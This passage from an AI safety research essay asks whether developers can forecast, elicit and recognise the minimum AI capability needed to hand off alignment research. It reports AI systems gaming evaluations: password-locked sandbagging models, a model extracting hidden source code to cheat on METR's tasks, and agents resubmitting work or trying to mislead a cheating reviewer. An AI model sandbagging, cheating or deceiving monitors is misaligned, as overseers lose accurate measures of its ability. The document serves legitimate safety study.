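According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the plateau usually appears only at amounts of compute well beyond what most researchers can afford. The paper compares the curve that has this plateau with a simpler one, in which the score rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute. Both fitted the available data almost perfectly. Beyond that range, the forecasts were highly reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics, but varied more in coding and planning. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) tests its predictions at ten times the compute. At a hundred times, it checks the forecast against only one large run, because a full test would have cost too much.

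These curves also describe performance on problems much like those in training. To predict how well a model will do alignment research, a developer must still guess how far skill at those problems will carry over.

### How forecasters have done

Most public forecasts predict how well the best AI will score on a benchmark by a certain date. A developer would be forecasting its own next model, with more information than outsiders have. Outsiders' mistakes still show which way people tend to err. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, experts and superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records) had earlier underestimated progress on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

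The institute's newer panel seems to have made the same mistake. Its median expert expected the best AI to score 14% in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, scored 33% on one of the benchmark's problem sets. The panel's median forecast for the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. Mythos Preview had reached 3 hours 6 minutes by May, so the forecast would be right only if progress almost stopped. If the horizon kept doubling every 4.2 months, it would pass 10 hours before the end of the year.

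Forecasts for 2025 were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast was about right on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and on RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering. It was fairly close on tests of computer use and software repair, but 20 points too low on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Some of the people who explained their Cybench forecasts had ignored the existing trend and argued that the benchmark was hard. The accuracy on RE-Bench is encouraging, since research engineering is part of what an adequate AI would have to do. But the Cybench result shows that forecasts can be close on most benchmarks and still greatly underestimate progress on one.

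The order in which AI masters tasks can also surprise forecasters. In *Hurtling through 2026*, one forecaster checks a set of predictions halfway through the year. One prediction at the low end was that AI would solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, and in July several systems got full marks. The prediction that AI would write a publishable mathematics paper from scratch was harder to judge. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people on X doubted that the agents could explain their results well enough.

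### The accuracy a developer would need

Suppose a developer can aim its next model at any score on Epoch's index, and the model misses that score by a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If the developer aims at the middle of an acceptable range W points wide, the chance of landing in the range is the probability that a standard normal variable lies between −W/(2σ) and W/(2σ). For a 95% chance, σ can be at most about a quarter of W, or about 0.8 points for a range 3 points wide.

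Epoch's trend of 14 points a year gives a rough idea of how accurate forecasts are now. Across the 15 steps between releases in the earlier table, the typical (root-mean-square) error of a forecast from that trend is 1.8 points, or 1.5 without Claude Fable 5, whose release date is a poor guide to when Anthropic trained it. These errors make the trend look more accurate than it is, because Epoch fitted it to the same period. But a developer might do better by using its own small experiments and checkpoints. Some of the error is also noise in the scores. For example, Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-5.3 Codex runs from 153.7 to 159.7.

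The developer also doesn't know where the minimum lies. The table combines a forecasting error of 1.5 points with different amounts of uncertainty about the minimum, assuming the two errors are independent.

| Width of the acceptable range | Minimum known exactly | Minimum uncertain by 2 points | Minimum uncertain by 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 68% | 45% | 23% |
| 6 points | 95% | 77% | 43% |
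| 10 points | over 99% | 95% | 66% |

Today's forecasts would be good enough for a wide range even if the minimum were somewhat uncertain, but for a narrow range they fail about a third of the time at best. Reducing σ to 0.8 points would also be hard when methods are changing. The regression quoted earlier implies that about 13% more compute adds 0.8 points, so a developer would have to know the benefit of a new training method to within roughly the effect of that much extra compute. The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that a model's place on the index determines whether it can do alignment research. If the last missing skill arrives suddenly or late, a good forecast of the index won't predict when.

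Overshooting is worse than falling short, so a careful developer would aim low. With σ = 1.5, a known minimum and a range 3 points wide, it would have to aim only half a point above the minimum to limit the chance of overshooting the range to 5%. About 36% of the time, the model would then be too weak, and the developer would have to train again. This would take time but do little other harm, as long as the developer can tell the model is too weak.

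## How much capability testing leaves hidden

A developer can find out that a model is too weak only by testing it, so testers try to bring out the best performance they can. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model can spot a flaw in a safety experiment. Its testers might work through five stages:

1. They ask the question plainly, then add worked examples or tell the model to reason step by step. For this they can use a "helpful-only" version, which the developer hasn't trained to refuse requests.
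2. They give the model tools, such as a way to run code or search past papers.
3. They write a scaffold, a program that calls the model again and again, keeps its notes and passes parts of the job to other copies.
4. They let the model try many times and choose the best answer.
5. They fine-tune the model, either on examples of good work or by rewarding good answers.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains that testers can use one helpful-only model with prompts and scaffolds to test many skills, but have to fine-tune separately for each skill. Testers can stop at any of these stages, so a score depends on both the model and the test set-up. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's ability that omits the set-up is really a claim about the test.

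### The gap as extra training compute

The benefits of elicitation are hard to compare across tests, because ten points on a mathematics test may not mean the same as ten points on a test of general knowledge. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted these benefits into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. They compared the score of a model trained with compute C to its score with some improvement, such as a new tool. The gain is C′/C, where C′ is their estimate of the training compute that would have produced the second score without the improvement.

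One example is a checking model that picks the best of many solutions to a mathematics problem. Training the checker on people's judgments of every step, instead of only the final answer, raised the score by about 8 points. Using about 200 times as much training compute had raised it by 20 points. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, the better checker raised the score as much as using about 8 times the compute would have (200^(8/20)).

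The table gives one case for each of the five kinds of improvement in the review. Most of the figures are lower bounds, because the improved model beat a larger model that lacked the improvement.

| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Calculator, search engine and calendar | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | unchanged |
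| Prompting | Reasoning step by step | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | An agent that searches through possible solutions | over 10 on short programming problems | none | 80 times |
| Choosing among solutions | A checker that rates 100 attempts | over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Better data | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | about 5 on science tests, over 67 on harder mathematics | 10% | unchanged |

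Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. For one mathematics test, their formula gave a gain of 1.2 million, which they considered implausible. The gains are also often narrow, since learning to use a calculator doesn't make a model better at everything.

If a fivefold gain did apply generally, it would be worth about 10 points on Epoch's index, according to the regression quoted earlier. That is three times the median step between releases and about nine months of progress at the current trend. The techniques in the table probably add less today, because developers now train models to reason at length and use tools. But nobody knows which techniques testers will discover next. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers leave a safety buffer by taking precautions at a lower capability level than the one they consider dangerous.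 With a 10-point buffer, a developer trying to stop at the minimum would have to stop several models early.

### Planting an ability and looking for it

Testers can't know whether they have found everything an ordinary model can do. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, addressed this by hiding abilities on purpose. They trained a model to answer as well as it could when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. In coding, for example, a model with 7 billion parameters learned to imitate one with 1 billion. The team then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password, and compared the result with the model's score with it.

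Fine-tuning on good examples recovered most of the hidden performance. Tasks with long answers often needed only one example, while multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred. Training on one subject usually unlocked others too, even when each subject had its own password. But when the examples came from a weaker model, the locked model stayed below its true level on many tasks, however many examples it saw.

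The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, for cases where nobody can demonstrate the task but somebody can recognise a right answer. This recovered most of the ability in coding and criticising code. It did much worse in mathematics, because the locked model was imitating one that almost never solved the problems, so there were few successes to reward. When the locked model produced random text, reinforcement learning recovered nothing.

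These conditions make it hard to test an AI's skill at alignment research. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable when a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people who write the examples. The least capable AI that can do alignment research would be about as good as the best human experts, so few people could write the examples. Reinforcement learning needs somebody who can score the answers, which is difficult for conceptual research, as described earlier.

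The planted abilities may also be easier to find than natural ones, because the strong model had trained specifically on the task before the team locked it. In a small experiment with models locked from the start of their training, unlocking took two to four times as many examples. The method covers only abilities that some prompt could reveal, not those that appear when somebody adds new tools.

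A later study, *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025), compared more methods of recovering hidden abilities. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), the study found that prompting and fine-tuning could recover them, but steering, which alters a network's internal activity while it runs, could not. On code, only fine-tuning worked.

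Le and colleagues partly overturn the verdict on steering. They record the network's activity when it answers well and when it answers badly, and find the direction v in which the two differ. They then replace the activity h with

h − (h·v)v + t\*v,

where t\* is the position along v when the model answers well. In one model the locked state was at −28 and the unlocked state at +68. Accuracy stayed low until the setting was about 60% of the way across, and then jumped. Setting the position to zero recovered only 26% of the lost performance because zero is below that threshold. Setting it to t\* recovered nearly all of it.

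Across eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the method recovered 94% to 101% of the lost performance on multiple-choice questions, about as much as fine-tuning. On three models that Hofstätter's team had released, it recovered 99%, 94% and 44%. The method failed on models protected by circuit-breaking, a defence that redirects the network's activity every time the model runs and so undoes any fixed change. It also needs examples of the model answering well, or at least correct answers to feed through it, and a developer looking for an ability that no one has seen may have neither.

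Because of the threshold, a weak attempt at elicitation could leave these models' scores flat even though they had the full ability, so a developer shouldn't conclude much if a few new prompts don't change the score.

Fine-tuning has held up best as a general method. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), which uses the same kind of models, still describes it as the most widely adopted approach and a strong one. But if fine-tuning raises a score, it might have taught the model the skill instead of uncovering it. *Bits That Count* proposes distinguishing these cases by how much information the training supplied, since a few bits from a single example can often unlock an ability the model already has. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* finds that adjusting only 10 to 100 randomly chosen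 parameters can recover up to half of a performance gap. Whether fine-tuning taught a skill or uncovered it matters less for Min-H than for most purposes, because the roadmap lets a developer add narrow skills.

### How much scores in 2026 depended on the test

Tests can miss a lot of capability even when researchers haven't deliberately hidden it. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of them at AISI, gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 far more room to work than tests usually allow. They raised the token limit, summarised old material when the conversation grew too long, and let the models submit answers repeatedly. The table shows the average gain from raising the token limit.

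| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
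| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two tests varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. Models gained little on the two software tests, partly because the usual limits on those tests are already generous. In a separate set of 71 hacking tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at a limit of 50 million tokens, so AISI couldn't tell how high they would have scored with a larger one.

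Newer models generally made better use of the extra room, solving harder problems more reliably. A test with a fixed limit can therefore understate each generation's capability by more than the last, which makes the steps between models look smaller than they are. If the elicitation gap in the earlier illustration grew by one point per generation instead of staying the same, a developer taking steps of 4 points would measure steps of 3.

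A model's score also depends on its scaffold. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a software repair test of 33% with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. ARC-AGI-3 shows that even a very strong model can depend heavily on its scaffold, although the paper's starting hypothesis was that stronger models would depend less on theirs.

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly on the benchmark's games. The official set-up deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. When the record grew too long, the set-up also deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deleted moves with summaries, as its own products do. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and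 it wrote about a sixth as much text.

OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize then measured a similar effect itself. On the same day, it scored GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% on its standard set-up and 99.9% on a second one that keeps the model's reasoning and summarises long conversations. The standard run cost about $26,000 and the second about $19,000. Even with the reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7% on the second set-up. ARC Prize now reports both scores, using the standard set-up to compare companies on equal terms and the other to see what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it.

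A developer that wants to know whether it has gone too far needs the second kind of number, but it can't mix the two kinds when it measures the step from one model to the next. According to TNW, many news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% Sol scored in the standard set-up, so about 37 points of the 92-point gap came from changing the test.

The widest spread concerns a model that cheated. METR (2026) tested Sol in June on its software tasks and found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR could treat such attempts in three ways, and each gave a very different 50% time horizon:

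| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. If the horizon doubles every 4.2 months, as AISI estimated for the 80% horizon, a 24-fold gap is about 19 months of progress. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, since a model that takes a shortcut hasn't shown whether it could have done the work properly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR also thinks prompts and the wording of tasks affect how often a model cheats,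 so the cheating rate partly reflects the test.

METR judged that Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and other scores that OpenAI had shared. A developer trying to stop at the minimum would have a problem if it had to rely on the same evidence, because the trend is least useful when a model might have departed from it.

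### Errors in both directions

Tests that underestimate an AI's capability can lead a developer past the acceptable range, while overestimates make it stop too soon. The earlier illustration treated stopping too soon only as lost time, which is correct if the developer discovers the error before the handoff. After a handoff nobody checks each result, and an AI with an inflated score is more likely to do the job badly, which is one of the two risks Greenblatt and Stastny weigh.

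The way attempts are counted can inflate scores even without cheating. McFadyen and colleagues count an attempt as a success if any of the submitted answers is correct, even if the model can't tell which one it is. When they counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most of the tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and only 9 when it wasn't. No one can give a model that feedback on an argument about whether a successor AI is safe. A model that produces one good argument in ten is useful to a person who can pick out the good one, but may be useless after a handoff.

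Testers can also help an AI too much. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) distinguishes an agent's average performance from the best it can do with enough resources to get past incidental failures. To find the latter, it recommends letting people clear obstacles unrelated to the skill being tested, such as a refusal or a broken server. This is sensible for estimating danger, but average performance matters more for handing alignment research to an AI, because the AI will have to deal with its own obstacles reliably.

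A developer could therefore use two estimates for two decisions. It could stop training when the upper estimate reaches the minimum, and hand over alignment research only when a cautious estimate of ordinary performance does. Suppose, for illustration, that the minimum were a time horizon of 100 hours. OpenAI would stop training because Sol's upper figure is over 270 hours, but it would not hand over yet because the lower figure is 11.3 hours. It would then use the pause to reduce the cheating and test again. This protects against both training too far and handing over too soon, but it can put the developer at a serious disadvantage. If the true figure were near 11.3 hours, OpenAI would have stopped far too early while a rival gained on it.

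### Have developers already passed the minimum?

If tests can miss this much, a company might already have an adequate AI without knowing it. If tests understated a model's capability by 10 points on Epoch's index, the error would be roughly the difference between GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra.

For work that a program can score, testing seems unlikely to have missed a model capable enough to do alignment research. Scores on software tests barely rose when McFadyen's team raised the limits. OpenAI's agents still failed at most of its longer research tasks in October, though the company has every reason to get the most out of them. METR didn't believe that Sol could fully automate AI research, despite the upper figure of 270 hours. A model would need a large and very general hidden ability to be adequate despite these results.

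The ability to do conceptual research is harder to rule out. Companies put less effort into eliciting it, and the methods that worked best on planted abilities need good examples or a reliable judge. Redwood Research also requires the AI to try about as hard on the problem as a person would, which tests can easily miss. It isn't settled which skills a handoff needs, so nobody can yet write a conclusive test. But an adequate AI would also need the skills that can be scored, and the evidence suggests that today's models lack some of those.

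Greenblatt argues that even if a developer has unknowingly passed the minimum, ability that nobody has elicited is harmless if the AI can't use it against the developer. This is persuasive for gaps that come from clumsy testing. Without its earlier reasoning, Sol couldn't use its full skill at the games for its own ends or for the testers'. In that situation the model is neither useful nor especially dangerous, and the developer has lost little by not noticing the ability.

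The reply assumes that the two kinds of access match, and they might not. Because of its training or because it is deliberately underperforming, a model could fail to apply itself to safety research and still reason well about its own aims. The planted-ability experiments are closer to this case, since the locked models had the skill all along and testers saw none of it. The methods that unlocked those models offer some reassurance, but only for skills that testers can demonstrate or score.

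Even when the reply is right, it covers only the model the developer has now. A developer that overlooks an adequate model will train a stronger one, which may be easier to elicit and already too capable. Hidden ability can also become usable without any new training. OpenAI nearly tripled Sol's score on the public games by changing two settings, and Davidson and colleagues point out that many people outside the original developer can make such improvements cheaply. A company that stops training at the minimum would also have to retest its model after each significant change to the tools and scaffolds around it, because any of these changes could be another step up in capability.

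## Whether an adequate model can be recognised without a stronger one

A developer that retests its model after every change also has to know what a pass looks like. One objection to stopping at the minimum is that nobody can recognise an adequate alignment researcher until a stronger model exists. If so, a developer would have to build the very model it wanted to avoid, only to learn that it could have stopped earlier. The objection combines three claims:

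- Adequacy shows only in hindsight, once the research has succeeded or a later model has done better.
- Only a better researcher can see the flaws in a model's research.
- Nobody knows which skill is missing until a model has it.

### Adequacy in hindsight

The claim about hindsight is partly true. Redwood Research wants tests that predict how an AI will behave on tasks nobody could have checked, at a scale a developer can't afford to run even once. Some of those tasks, such as building a more capable AI, are too risky to rehearse. So no test before a handoff can prove that the handoff will go well.

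A stronger model wouldn't prove the weaker one adequate either. If the stronger model solved a problem in alignment research, the developer could test whether the weaker one solves it too. But the result would be weak evidence about the next problem, and handing research over to the stronger model would be just as untried.

A developer can still decide to use a model without proof that it is adequate. Redwood suggests that the developer compare a handoff with the alternatives and go ahead once its best guess is that the handoff is better. The decision then depends on the time left as well as on the model. A developer two years ahead of its rivals might sensibly keep testing a model that a developer two months ahead should use.

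A long trial can also show the developer, before the handoff, some of what it would otherwise learn only afterwards. Suppose the AI would have five months to work after the handoff, at 50 times human speed. A one-month trial would produce about four years of human work, and the developer would have to extrapolate only to a period of work five times as long. But Greenblatt expects that in some fields, people will need many months or years to check a project that would take them several years to do. If checking took a quarter as long as doing the work, checking the trial would take about a year of expert time, and experts could divide it among themselves only as far as the project splits into separate parts.

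### Which kinds of research people can judge

The claim about flaws is true of only some research. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* sorts research by how people evaluate it, not by the skill needed to produce it. Einstein's relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it counts as normal science under this classification because observations and mathematics could test it.

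| Kind of research | How people judge it | Examples in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable targets | Whether a score improved | Making a model flatter its users or cheat less often |
| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and mathematics | Finding out whether punishing bad intentions in a model's written reasoning removes its cheating or only hides it |
| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing | Threat models, safety cases and overall strategy |

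Carlsmith thinks humans have a fairly strong record of judging normal science, but that disagreements in conceptual fields such as philosophy and futurism last a very long time. He is most optimistic about automating the alignment research that experiments can test. Two studies from the summer of 2026 are consistent with this view.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested agents on ten measurable failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to prompts that get around safety training. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one GPU, and the search lasted up to 48 hours. Three to five benchmarks measured the share of the gap to a perfect score that each attempt closed. The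 agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

For all ten failures, the best method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger and mostly persisted in Petri, an automated audit that tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. In a separate test, agents that optimised only one benchmark found no method that generalised.

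Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures, giving each up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. However, the safety researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts, so part of it is luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

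In this study, people had named each failure and built the benchmarks before the agents started. The agents could not have worked on a failure that nobody had measured. The study also doesn't show whether the improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. The study is good evidence that an AI can search for fixes and that a developer can recognise this ability without a stronger model, but it doesn't show that the same AI could decide what needs fixing.

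In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) removed the score. They gave agents running Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model built for tables have changed from the data it learned from. The agents had six days, $3,000 of credit for using AI models and separate computing power for experiments. The papers' authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

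The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing broken computing environments. The human help was mostly logistical, such as fixing a fault in the agent software and extending the deadline by a day. The authors scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. The agents started with hypotheses much like the authors' own, but dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both runs ended with more than half of the credit unspent.

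Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. When the team reran one question with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model failed in most of the same ways. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research. The results are therefore weak evidence about what the best models of late 2026 can do.

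They are better evidence about recognition. People who had spent months on a question could say with confidence that the agents hadn't answered it. But these were clear failures. A nearly adequate model would produce borderline work, which people judge much less reliably. Kirgis and colleagues cite two occasions when NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

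Neither study tested purely conceptual research, such as the argument that a successor AI is safe. Such research is the main concern of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). If automated research finds no way to align the next AI, the developer at least knows it has failed, but if the research looks convincing and contains errors that both people and AIs miss, the developer builds the next AI believing it is safe. This can happen even if no AI is hostile. Several copies of one model may share the same blind spot, so their agreement would add little evidence that the research is correct.

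### Whether a stronger judge would help

A stronger model might find errors that everyone else misses, but the developer would then have to decide whether to believe it. Its verdict on a safety argument is itself conceptual research. If people can't judge the argument, they can't judge a verdict given without reasons either, and asking a still stronger model only repeats the problem.

A stronger model can even provide worse evidence. Carlsmith gives the example of a detective who believes an alibi partly because it seems too detailed and consistent for the suspect to have made up. If the suspect were a superintelligence, the detail would prove nothing. Similarly, a developer has more reason to trust a good argument from an AI that couldn't have faked one. This is a reason to judge a model near the minimum capability needed rather than ask a much more capable model about it.

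A stronger judge is useful when its findings are easier to check than to make. If it points to a faulty step or proposes an experiment that settles the question, people can confirm the flaw without trusting the judge. They can't confirm the absence of flaws this way, because the judge may have missed some or withheld them. A stronger model can therefore show that a weaker one is inadequate much more easily than it can show that the weaker one is adequate. But the developer in this objection has an adequate model and doesn't know it, so the developer needs a verdict of adequacy, which is harder to trust.

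A judge of equal ability can also find flaws. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents had copies of the same model review their drafts, and these reviews raised many of the same objections as the human experts. For example, the agent working on tables tried six hand-designed statistics, which failed, and concluded that no detector of the kind it wanted could work. One of the paper's original authors called this "a huge leap", and the agent's own reviewer had also objected that the six failures didn't prove it. The agents responded to such criticism by adding caveats, and they gave the fatal objections about as much weight as the minor ones.

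So a model no better than the one that made the flaws could find them. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the agents' own reviewers never accepted a draft. They reviewed only bad papers, so they may have recognised bad work or they may have been inclined to reject anything. Another AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. A developer could test this by mixing in papers that experts consider good and seeing whether the reviewer can tell them apart from the bad ones.

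Chen and colleagues also relied on a judge no stronger than the models it judged, using Opus 4.8 to check its own copies for cheating. It flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and in some it had tried to mislead the reviewer. The study reported no methods from the 39 attempts, but the count includes only the cheating that Opus 4.8 noticed. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

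Carlsmith has a more general reply to the claim that judging alignment research takes a better researcher. He argues that anyone who thinks people could eventually solve alignment on their own must also think that people can recognise a solution. He says this reply is limited because people usually have good reason to think that a human colleague is honestly trying, and they may have less reason to think so of an AI. His argument also won't persuade Yudkowsky, who doubts that unenhanced humans can solve the problem in time.

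### Tests that need no stronger model

A judge can have an advantage without being more capable. It may already have the answer, have more time, or be able to choose a question whose answer is easy to check. Greenblatt and Carlsmith propose several tests that work in one of these ways.

**Unpublished results.** A developer can ask the AI to reproduce or improve on research that its training data can't contain. Redwood Research suggests unpublished work from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and from CLR, another research group, because it may resemble the conceptual research that is hardest to check. The supply of such work is limited, and it stops being a good test once a developer tunes its models against it. Reproducing it would also mainly show that the AI reasons like those researchers, and other experts may think the researchers were wrong.

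**Rediscovery from restricted data.** The developer trains a model on text from before a certain date, or removes a field such as string theory from its training, and tests how far it gets towards rediscovering the missing knowledge on its own. Greenblatt expects analogies of this kind to allow the most thorough testing, since people can check the progress of an AI that starts from very little. But they are laborious to set up. A full training run on old data is expensive, and the resulting model may differ in ability from the one the developer wants to judge.

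Experts can give the AI real research tasks and review the results, as in the NeurIPS study. This tests the right kind of work, but Greenblatt expects it to be reliable only as far as people can oversee that work. In conceptual research, people often can't get a more accurate answer by trying harder. Carlsmith points out that philosophers agree more about what counts as good work than about the answers, so experts can at least grade narrow questions. Developers can also plant subtle mistakes in an argument and check whether the AI helps reviewers catch ones they would normally miss.

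**Held-out domains.** A developer can leave one checkable skill out of training and test it later. In Greenblatt's example, an AI never trained on forecasting gets a large budget and has to predict events that are missing from its data. A good researcher would work out how to forecast well, perhaps by training a copy of itself, and would weigh many kinds of evidence. Forecasting uses some of the same judgment as strategy, and the developer can look up the answers. Once the developer trains the AI on forecasting directly, the test becomes a much weaker measure of its general judgment.

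To judge an AI on work that nobody can check, a developer has to generalise from work that people can check. Carlsmith's example uses physics problems at three levels of difficulty. If people can mark only the first two levels, they can train an AI on the first and test it on the second, which gives some evidence about how it will do on the third. Greenblatt would ideally like something like a scaling law that predicts how well an AI will do on tasks of a given length and difficulty from the quality of the oversight in its training. Developers could also vary the AI's capability, and so use weaker models to predict how stronger ones will behave.

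He doesn't expect such clean measurements. He calls this kind of extrapolation "nontrivial" and such testing in general "pretty tricky", and thinks it would be a huge mess if a developer had to do it all in a few months. Extrapolating from weaker models would also fail if a new ability appeared suddenly.

In 2023, Burns and colleagues tested whether supervision from a weaker source could bring out a stronger model's abilities. Carlsmith considers this "weak-to-strong generalisation" especially important for judging work that people can't evaluate. By 2026, AI agents were researching it themselves. In a study by Wen and colleagues, which Kirgis and colleagues summarise, parallel agents looked for better ways to train a stronger model under a weaker one's supervision, and did better than humans in a limited comparison.

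Chen and colleagues have since tried a version with models close to the frontier. Claude Sonnet 5, which scores 156 on Epoch's index, wrote training data to correct an early checkpoint of Opus 4.8, which scores 158. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. The result is encouraging, but the gap between the two models is smaller than the margin of error on many of the index's scores. Sonnet 5 was also optimising against the kind of audit that scored it, whereas Petri was an independent check in the main experiments.

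All of this work uses a benchmark or audit to judge whether the stronger model has done well. A developer handing over conceptual research would have neither. The experiments can still show which training methods generalise furthest from weak supervision, but the developer would have to hope that the same methods do so on conceptual research.

These tests are also valid only if the model is trying, so a developer has to rule out scheming by some other means. Even with an honest model, repeated tuning against the same tests would make the scores overstate its ability, so Greenblatt recommends holding some tests back.

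### Skills nobody has thought to test

A model can pass tests of every skill its developer knows about and still lack another that it needs. Greenblatt warns that there may be other hard-to-predict skills that lag, besides those described earlier. If so, and if only a model with the missing skill can reveal the gap, developers would find out too late.

Before running their experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators who work on AI to predict how the agents would fail. Nine of the eleven who answered one question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, and seven of eleven expected them to select or manipulate their results to look better. Instead, the agents overcame nearly every technical obstacle and tended to abandon attractive claims in favour of negative results. Ten of the twelve collaborators correctly predicted that the agents would take shortcuts,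 but the group was wrong about some of the skills that would hold the agents back.

But nobody needed a stronger model to correct them. The agents' logs showed weaknesses including poor judgment about when a question had been answered, failure to go back and start again, and a weak grasp of how much time and money remained. A developer can use such a list to train the missing skills.

It is harder to know whether the list of weaknesses is complete. The agents gave up on their best ideas so early that the experiment provides little evidence about whether they could have turned a promising result into a good paper. A developer may have to fix one weakness before it can see the next. Members of the team also disagreed about whether the known weaknesses showed that the agents lacked creativity or that they had committed early to a conclusion, and these diagnoses would suggest different training.

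People can cover for some of a model's missing skills. In a partial handoff, the model needs only the skills for the work it is given, so an unknown weakness elsewhere matters less. People also stay involved and can notice problems, but this slows the work to their speed.

### What a missed recognition costs

Suppose an adequate model passes the developer's test with probability p, and the developer trains another generation whenever a model fails. The chance of exactly k failures before the first pass is (1 − p)^k × p, so the expected number of extra generations is (1 − p)/p, which is 0.67 if p is 0.6 and 2.3 if p is 0.3. These generations are the delay k in the earlier overshoot formula, so with steps of 4 points they add about 2.7 and 9.3 points to the average overshoot.

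The NeurIPS figures give a rough idea of how large p might be. If a rerun would reject about half of the accepted papers, a test of one paper and one round of conference review would have a p of about 0.5, which means one extra generation on average. A developer would use more papers and more careful reviewers, which would average out random disagreement but not a mistake that all the reviewers share.

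In practice, p would tend to rise from one generation to the next, because later models are better and produce more obviously good work, and the developer learns from its mistakes and improves the test. If p were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 for the first three generations and 0.9 after that, the expected delay would be about 1.2 generations instead of 2.3. But p could fall if stronger models produced research that was less familiar and harder for people to follow.

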